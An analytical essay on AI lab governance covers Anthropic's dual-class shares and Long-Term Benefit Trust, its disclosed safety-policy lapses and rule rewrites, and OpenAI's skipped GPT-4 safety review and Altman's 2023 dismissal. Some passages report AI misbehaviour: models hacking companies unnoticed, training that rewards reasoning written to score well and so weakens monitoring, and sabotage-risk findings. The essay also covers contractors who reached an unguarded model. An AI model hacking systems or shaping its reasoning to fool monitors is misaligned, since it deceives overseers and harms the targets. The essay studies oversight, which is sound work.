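Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The company had earlier asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control over most corporate matters, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The last terms before the offering, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provide for five classes of stock:

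| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company whose members are the co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
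| T | LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

The 50.1% lets the founders fill only the board seats that the trust does not, including the one investors used to fill. On a full board, the trust would therefore have picked four directors and the founders three.

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote but own only about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which makes about 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that there are roughly 17 billion shares overall. If the founders give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to, they will own about 2% of the company and keep their 50.1% of the vote.

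The founders have to agree on how to use their Class F share. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg notes that the trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust and the founders together elect every director, so outside investors can no longer replace the board if they object to Anthropic holding back a profitable model. This is a clear advantage for safety, but the arrangement gives much less protection if the founders themselves want to depart from the policy. Two of them, including the chief executive, sit on the board, and outside stockholders cannot outvote the founders.

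The trust's power has also weakened an ordinary check on the company. Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. At most listed companies, only independent directors could sit on that committee.

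### How others can override the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic left ways to change the trust. In 2023, Morley and colleagues listed three. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

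The last route is the controversial one. Morley and colleagues called it "a kind of failsafe", and the required supermajority was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. Before November 2025, one threshold in the certificate was 75% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries. That figure excluded the Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock, and the certificate also had an alternative that depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

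*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, as saying that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. These two large investors, which had an obvious interest in new products, therefore could not vote to weaken the trust. But excluding their shares made it easier for the other shareholders to do so. Amazon and Google each reportedly owned less than 15% of the company. If they had owned 15% each, holders of the other 70% would have had all the votes, and 75% of those votes would have represented only 52.5% of the company.

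According to loops, by September 2026 the certificate no longer contained a way for other stockholders to override the trust. loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. This would make legal sense because Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the trust could vote against one that harmed Class T. An amendment to the trust agreement could instead change who the trustees are, or what they may do, without changing the share's rights.

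The public offering changed the balance of votes again. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, without any votes from the public. The founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own. The employees' support presumably comes through their Class E stock.

For comparison, suppose the old 75% threshold applied to the new general vote. The founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 24.9 percentage points, almost exactly half of Class A's 49.9. They already own some Class A shares. If they own a tenth of them, those shares add about 5 points, and the founders would need about 20 of the 45 points that belong to everyone else, or 44%. With the same holding and an 85% threshold, they would need about two-thirds of everyone else's votes.

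A percentage threshold of this kind would force the founders to persuade many outside investors. Employees are a different sort of check, because many of them understand the models far better than a pension fund does, and some would know if the company had broken its safety policy. But they also own stock and work for the people who would be asking for their votes. The founders might find it easy to win them over if a trust-elected board had just stopped a release that the staff had spent a year preparing, but the staff might be the hardest group to convince if the founders wanted to remove the trust to cover up a dangerous mistake.

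### Is the trust powerless?

The critical post of 2024 argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the exact conditions for overriding it. If a modest group of stockholders could rewrite the trust after a decision they disliked, the trustees would have power only when those stockholders did not object. The trustees would probably know this and avoid decisions that might provoke an override, so the absence of overrides would not show that the trust was strong.

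In October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that appeared to include the trust. The voting agreement might matter as much as the trust agreement, because it could in principle require the trust to elect particular directors.

Anthropic and its lawyers had a reasonable case for some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake. If they became incompetent or began to pursue a private cause, neither the public nor the company's customers could vote them out. Careless trustees might also install directors who abandoned the safety policy altogether. Morley and colleagues called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which was another reason to want a way to stop it.

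The argument supports an override that is hard to use and whose terms, including the threshold, are public. A regulator or an employee deciding whether to rely on the trust needs to know how many people, and which ones, could override its decisions.

The S-1 answered part of the criticism. Anthropic has now described the trust's authority over the board in a document that investors can sue over if the description is materially false. The trust's majority is now a permanent feature of the share structure rather than a promise about a future stage. The filing also made the feared investor revolt less plausible, because outside stockholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote and cannot reach a supermajority of it while the founders vote together against them.

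The filing shifted the concern from outside investors to the founders. A trust that could resist Amazon and Google but not the people who run Anthropic would be useful against outside commercial pressure, but much less so against a chief executive who had persuaded himself and his colleagues that a release was safe. Most departures from a safety policy would probably be of the second kind, because executives, not investors, decide how to apply the policy.

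The trust will gain influence over the company if enough of the founders leave. Their Class F share will then disappear, ordinary stockholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not elect, and the board will be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware law, stockholders can usually remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If that rule applied to the directors elected by the trust, the trustees would lose much of their ability to replace a director who had made a bad decision about safety.

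## Breaches Anthropic has disclosed and rules it has rewritten

Anthropic has admitted several times to lapses in the safeguards and tests its safety policy relies on. No public account of these lapses describes the board or the LTBT halting a model or ordering a correction in response, though they may have acted in private. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, and some revisions loosened a rule that the company had just failed to meet or would soon have to meet.

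### The four shortfalls of 2024

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its safety policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four failures to meet "the full letter" of the rules. All four concerned evaluations, the tests of whether a model is getting close to a dangerous capability.

| What the first version required | What Anthropic did | What changed in version 2.0 |
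|---|---|---|
| Tests at least every three months | Finished one round three days late | The interval became six months |
| On one reading, a policy update before any change to the placeholder tests of autonomy | Changed the tests without updating the policy | Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step | Anthropic began to track these gaps |
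| Tests that give warning well before a model becomes dangerous | Did not design the tests in one domain to show this margin | Informal estimates replaced the fixed margin |

The margin in the last row was a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that also accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. With a sixfold margin, a model that only just passed one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next, but nobody could be sure of this without evidence for the margin. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

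Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That is obviously right for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities gives false reassurance, though Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely.

In at least three of the four cases, Anthropic relaxed the rule it had failed to meet. It had a reasonable argument, since the three-month deadline had led teams to rush tests. But one of the changes also removed the board's role in approving evaluations in advance, which the first version of the policy had required. Anthropic dropped that requirement because its best tests changed too often. Its account of the four shortfalls doesn't mention any response from the board or the trust.

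### Eleven months without the bioweapon filters

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a far more serious lapse. The company uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

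Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic technical training. The cause was a software flag intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the traffic.

Classifiers were central to the deployment safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, the month the gap opened. The policy then in force allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users, but only if Anthropic set criteria for trusting someone and showed that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, gave equivalent assurance. It is hard to see how access for contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted, through a system that kept no safety logs, could have met that standard. This looks like a clear breach of the policy's main promise, that safeguards would be in place when a model required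 them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

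The company also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar undiscovered problems, and raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms. A director who read it would have seen a reassuring rating nine months into the failure. Better reporting channels would not have helped, because an employee can only escalate a problem that someone has noticed.

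Contractors caused a second incident on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. That model was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

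The Next Web notes that the LTBT could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not. In a commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the trustees should at least do so next time. The case for a review is strong because the trust had gained this power in April and the company had just told it that an earlier report had missed a gap in the safeguards.

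### Training mistakes and a disputed deadline

The August report also has a section on "safety process failures", which Mowshowitz describes in detail. Several of these failures affect evidence that Anthropic uses to judge whether its models are safe.

The most important breach involves chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training also grades this reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it a worse guide to what the model will do. Anthropic tried to keep the reasoning out of the grading but repeatedly failed. It leaked into the grading in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the leaks, but later found more.

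In another case, Anthropic meant to train an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to report its own misbehaviour, but a bug led it to learn to misbehave instead. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the error.

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not specifically prohibit either mistake. Since February 2026 it has mostly required Anthropic to report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it has described, so Anthropic can satisfy the policy by publishing a failure. This encourages candour. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but now welcomes them because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. But the same rule means that a serious failure may never count as a breach that someone has to answer for.

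Outsiders allege that Anthropic also breached its policy by publishing a risk discussion late. Under version 3.0, as quoted by gentic.news, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published a risk update for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was weeks late, because the company's launch partners already had access. Anthropic treated a release to about 40 more organisations as public, and according to the post there is no principled reason to treat the earlier release differently.

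The complaint is reasonable, but the rule was too vague to settle it because Anthropic had not defined a public release. Anthropic revised the rule on these updates in May 2026, though the current version still depends on when the company "publicly" deploys a model.

### A security rule narrowed before a release

Anthropic can also avoid a breach by changing a rule before breaking it. The clearest example is from May 2025. The policy's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal a model's weights. Until 14 May, those attackers included Anthropic's own employees, apart from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

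Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. The new standard dropped the requirement for strong protection against theft of the weights by an engineer who had not been recruited by a government but knew the company's systems well enough to copy the weights without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change, one for each danger that ASL-3 addressed. It argued that a biological attack would become much more likely if many people could use an unguarded model, and that this would more probably happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The second danger was a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic worried mainly that such a model would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without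 being stolen.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because one thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could never take it back. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely. But it could have made the same argument on 31 March, when it issued version 2.1 with the broader promise. It did not explain why it changed its mind just before a launch.

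If Anthropic had missed the old standard, its chief executive and RSO could have approved interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, but they would have had to share the plan with the board and the LTBT. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic had promised to delete the model's weights. It would also have had to pause the training of equally capable models until it met the standard. Under the narrower rule, a weakness against sophisticated insiders triggered none of these requirements.

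The amendment also gave Anthropic an answer to critics. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the standard still covers corporate espionage teams, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One critic relayed a reply from Anthropic that the May change had dealt with this concern. The critic took this to mean that Anthropic regards staff at the companies that supply its computing power as insiders, and their executives as sophisticated insiders. If this interpretation is right, the footnote about insiders means the standard no longer covers some powerful outside actors, which few readers of the policy would have guessed.

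### What happened to the promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Version 2.1 described the whole policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 to cover any rival that reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

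In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise. What remains is an appendix with two narrower commitments to delay, both of which apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
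- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and careless, so Anthropic now makes no promise to stop in the situation that worries it. Under another commitment, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but it need not delay anything.

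The rewrite also removed a duty that was becoming harder to avoid. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement to show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had, however, voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

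Anthropic explained that its ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that US politics had turned against regulation. To show how hard the strictest safeguards would be for one company to implement, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgment that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

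Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would let rivals get ahead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

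Their main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a famous promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will face much less trouble if it calls the industry's risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and justifies a release anyway. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments, because it would have hurt Anthropic. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency. Some people also trust Anthropic less now, because they thought the promise was binding and the company did little to correct them.

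On balance, rewriting the policy was more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic did not expect to honour. But the old promise was useful because it made going ahead without safeguards embarrassing, and the new policy removes most of that embarrassment. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. It did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, though by then no general promise required it to.

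Anthropic has continued to adjust its thresholds. Until May 2026, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might significantly help such attackers but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. The practical effect of the change may be modest, because crossing the threshold would commit the company mainly to extending its existing protections to more kinds of use.

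Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's habit of rewriting its rules more than to any one edit. He expects the company to move a line when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway when a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He thinks its release decisions so far have been good. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event, even when following it seems pointless, because people in a hurry to release something will find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply.

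### Who approves a rewrite

The chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

The board can approve a change even if the trust objects. The policy does not require the board to wait, answer the objection or tell anyone about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees thought the May 2025 footnote was a mistake, because the change log contains only the company's reasons. Anthropic also did not mention the board's or the trust's views when it announced version 3.0.

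The rule also prevents the trustees from formally proposing a stricter policy, since changes must be proposed by the two executives whom the policy constrains. The board could use the same procedure to remove the trust's right to demand outside reviews. The trustees can replace directors, which might affect the next amendment but would probably come too late for this one.

Requiring the trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard would fix much of this. But executives might argue that every change was a clarification, and careless trustees could block sensible corrections. A milder rule might be enough, such as requiring Anthropic to publish such changes 60 days before they take effect, along with any objection from the trust. That would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing the insider rule a week before releasing Opus 4.

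### How far a board can rely on a Risk Report

Directors and trustees get much of their information about a model's dangers from Risk Reports. Outside reviewers have checked some of the reasoning in these reports, with mixed results.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the "very low" rating in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, attributing the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked unsuspecting companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered the hacks only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI, and doubts that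 its monitoring would catch something worse.

Anthropic staff disagreed about the new rating. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft. The model judged the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also disclosed that senior staff had argued for both ratings. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. Directors and trustees should have seen the internal feedback too, which matters because a one-word rating doesn't show the disagreement.

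METR had already reviewed the February report's section on automated research in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's updated review anticipated corrections, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The outside check worked, but only after the chief executive and RSO had approved the original report.

On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section. The review is the best available test of what a board receives. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the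 risk if it were higher.

For a director, the reason behind the rating matters as much as the rating. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the company can release a somewhat stronger model with the same monitoring and expect a similar result. But if the risk is low because the models are too weak to do serious harm, the company needs a new argument for each model that the risk is still low. A board that accepted the "low" rating without asking why could approve the next release because of safeguards that were never the main reason the risk was low.

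METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Directors are entitled to the full report and could have noticed the same thing. But the public version alone runs to 186 pages, and few directors could judge a monitoring system from a handful of examples without someone like METR to explain them. METR's review came out 67 days after Anthropic published the report.

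## OpenAI, 2022–2023: a skipped safety review and a reversed dismissal

Anthropic's directors get written reports on the risks of its models, but in 2022 OpenAI's directors depended mainly on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them what the company was doing. By several accounts, he did not tell them that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on users in India before the two companies' joint safety reviewers had approved it. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

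OpenAI did not publish its Preparedness Framework until December 2023, so neither episode was a departure from a published safety policy. But both exposed weaknesses that could cause such a policy to fail. The person the directors relied on to tell them about a skipped review did not do so, and when they used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, they could not make the decision last.

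### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, and built the models into its own products. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, including the results of deliberate attacks on the model. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

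Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through this process, but did not mention the test in India in its description of the DSB. Microsoft's statement may well be accurate, because the DSB could have reviewed GPT-4 after that test and before the public launch in March 2023. But a reader would not have guessed that anyone had used the model before the review.

### The test in India

Microsoft ran the test through Bing, its search engine. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that an independent director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

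According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman had also told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

If this account is right, the false assurance was worse than the silence about India. Directors who have heard nothing about a review can still ask whether it took place, but they have little reason to ask once they are told that the DSB has approved everything.

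Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, discussed the India test in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported her testimony that the model did not present a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, and said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes.

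Campbell's argument holds even if no one was harmed. If staff can skip a review whenever they believe a model is harmless, people are protected only when the staff are right, and one purpose of a review is to check whether they are. A company that gets used to skipping reviews of weak models may also find it hard to stop when the models become dangerous.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

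Fortune (2023) reported that an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tested in India months before the launch, told a user there, "You are alone and powerless". Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India. Neither report establishes that this was the test the DSB had not approved. Even if it was, a review might have missed the fault. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of the chatbot's later outbursts that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair argument for testing a model on a small group first, but the DSB could have considered it before the test began.

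The DSB's approval also provided only limited assurance. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She compared building AI models to alchemy and thought there was no clear-cut way to test their safety.

### An attempt to bypass the DSB

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared another model to bypass the DSB, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. TokenFeed reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the DSB.

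Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger allegation, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary. If Molo and Murati were talking about the same model, their accounts conflict on whether the DSB reviewed it. Molo put the allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit governance. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, assuming the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was an opinion about what directors should do, not evidence that the release happened as Molo described.

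According to TokenFeed, the review took place because an executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and knew whom to ask. OpenAI's part-time directors were much less likely to catch the discrepancy.

### Other things the directors did not hear

The directors' complaints went well beyond the DSB. Toner said in 2024 that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They also did not know that Altman owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. At the time of the trial, the Daily Journal quoted Toner as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

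Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that she had joined in 2018 believing OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She described lies, resistance to oversight, and concerns that senior executives had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, also worried about Altman's candour, but her main example is weaker. She disliked a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had financial interests. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) includes a report that both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis was also close to Musk, with whom she has four children.

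Altman rejected the attacks on his honesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

### The dismissal

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. It had clear authority to do so because it also governed the for-profit company. Three of its six directors were independent and held no equity. The board did not need investors' consent and, as Fortune (2023) reported, did not consult the largest ones.

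OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman were already a majority of the board and could act in a day.

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's ability to carry out its responsibilities. The announcement gave no examples. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive and said that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. Brockman resigned the same day.

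The directors had gathered evidence beforehand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, testified that he prepared a memo after discussions with the three independent directors. He recalled in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that either Adam D'Angelo or all three asked him to collect supporting screenshots. Murati later testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

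The directors seem to have dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and false or missing information about safety reviews was one reason for that. At the trial, former directors said they had removed him over repeated problems with his honesty and openness and his "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The India test probably added to their distrust, and TechCrunch calls it one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. But it would be a mistake to describe the dismissal as punishment for the test, which had happened about a year earlier and was not mentioned in the board's announcement.

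### How the decision came apart

No one could legally overrule the directors, but the directors needed other people's cooperation to run OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied the computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2024). *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that more than 750 signed and that they threatened to resign and join Microsoft.

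The threat was credible because Microsoft would have hired them. In the message announcing his return, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not get his job back. Most employees who quit on principle have to look for work, but these employees could have moved together to a company that already had the computers and deep ties to OpenAI's technology.

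The board's side also weakened. It replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. If the remaining directors had held out, they might have kept full control of the company but lost nearly all its employees.

On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman. The settlement also replaced most of the directors.

| Before the dismissal | Initial board after Altman's return | Board from March 2024 |
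|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman (chair) | Bret Taylor (chair) | Bret Taylor (chair) |
| Sam Altman | Larry Summers | Larry Summers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Adam D'Angelo | Adam D'Angelo |
| Ilya Sutskever | | Sam Altman |
| Helen Toner | | Sue Desmond-Hellmann |
| Tasha McCauley | | Nicole Seligman |
| | | Fidji Simo |

The directors who had dismissed Altman secured a short delay before he got his board seat back. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. Its observer could attend meetings and would probably have had warning of another dismissal. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

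Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. The appointments of March 2024 support her concern, since none of the three new directors had made a career in AI safety. Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI later created a board committee for safety, the Safety and Security Committee.

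### What WilmerHale found

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which gave each side something:

- The board acted within its broad discretion, and its announcement accurately described its decision and reasons.
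- A breakdown of trust caused the dismissal. Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances did not.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- The board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns.

The safety finding can be reconciled with the directors' complaints about the DSB, despite the apparent conflict. A director might think GPT-4 safe enough to test in India and still object strongly to hearing about the test from an employee. That complaint would be about the chief executive, even though the missing information concerned safety. WilmerHale's conclusion rules out the popular story that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous product, but it does not show that the directors were properly informed about safety.

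The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means only that the board was free to keep him. The summary contains no finding that he had been candid.

The review calls for some caution because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. A finding that he had to be removed would have undone the settlement that gave them their seats. OpenAI also did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with the India test or the enhancements that Altman said the DSB had approved. Still, the firm criticised both sides, and its main finding agrees with what the former directors later said under oath.

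The new board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. This was a sensible response to the India episode, in which a director learned of a skipped review only because an employee happened to mention it.

### Did the board defeat itself?

Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. On this view, OpenAI's internal check was about as strong as a company could design, and it failed as soon as it threatened the interests of investors and staff.

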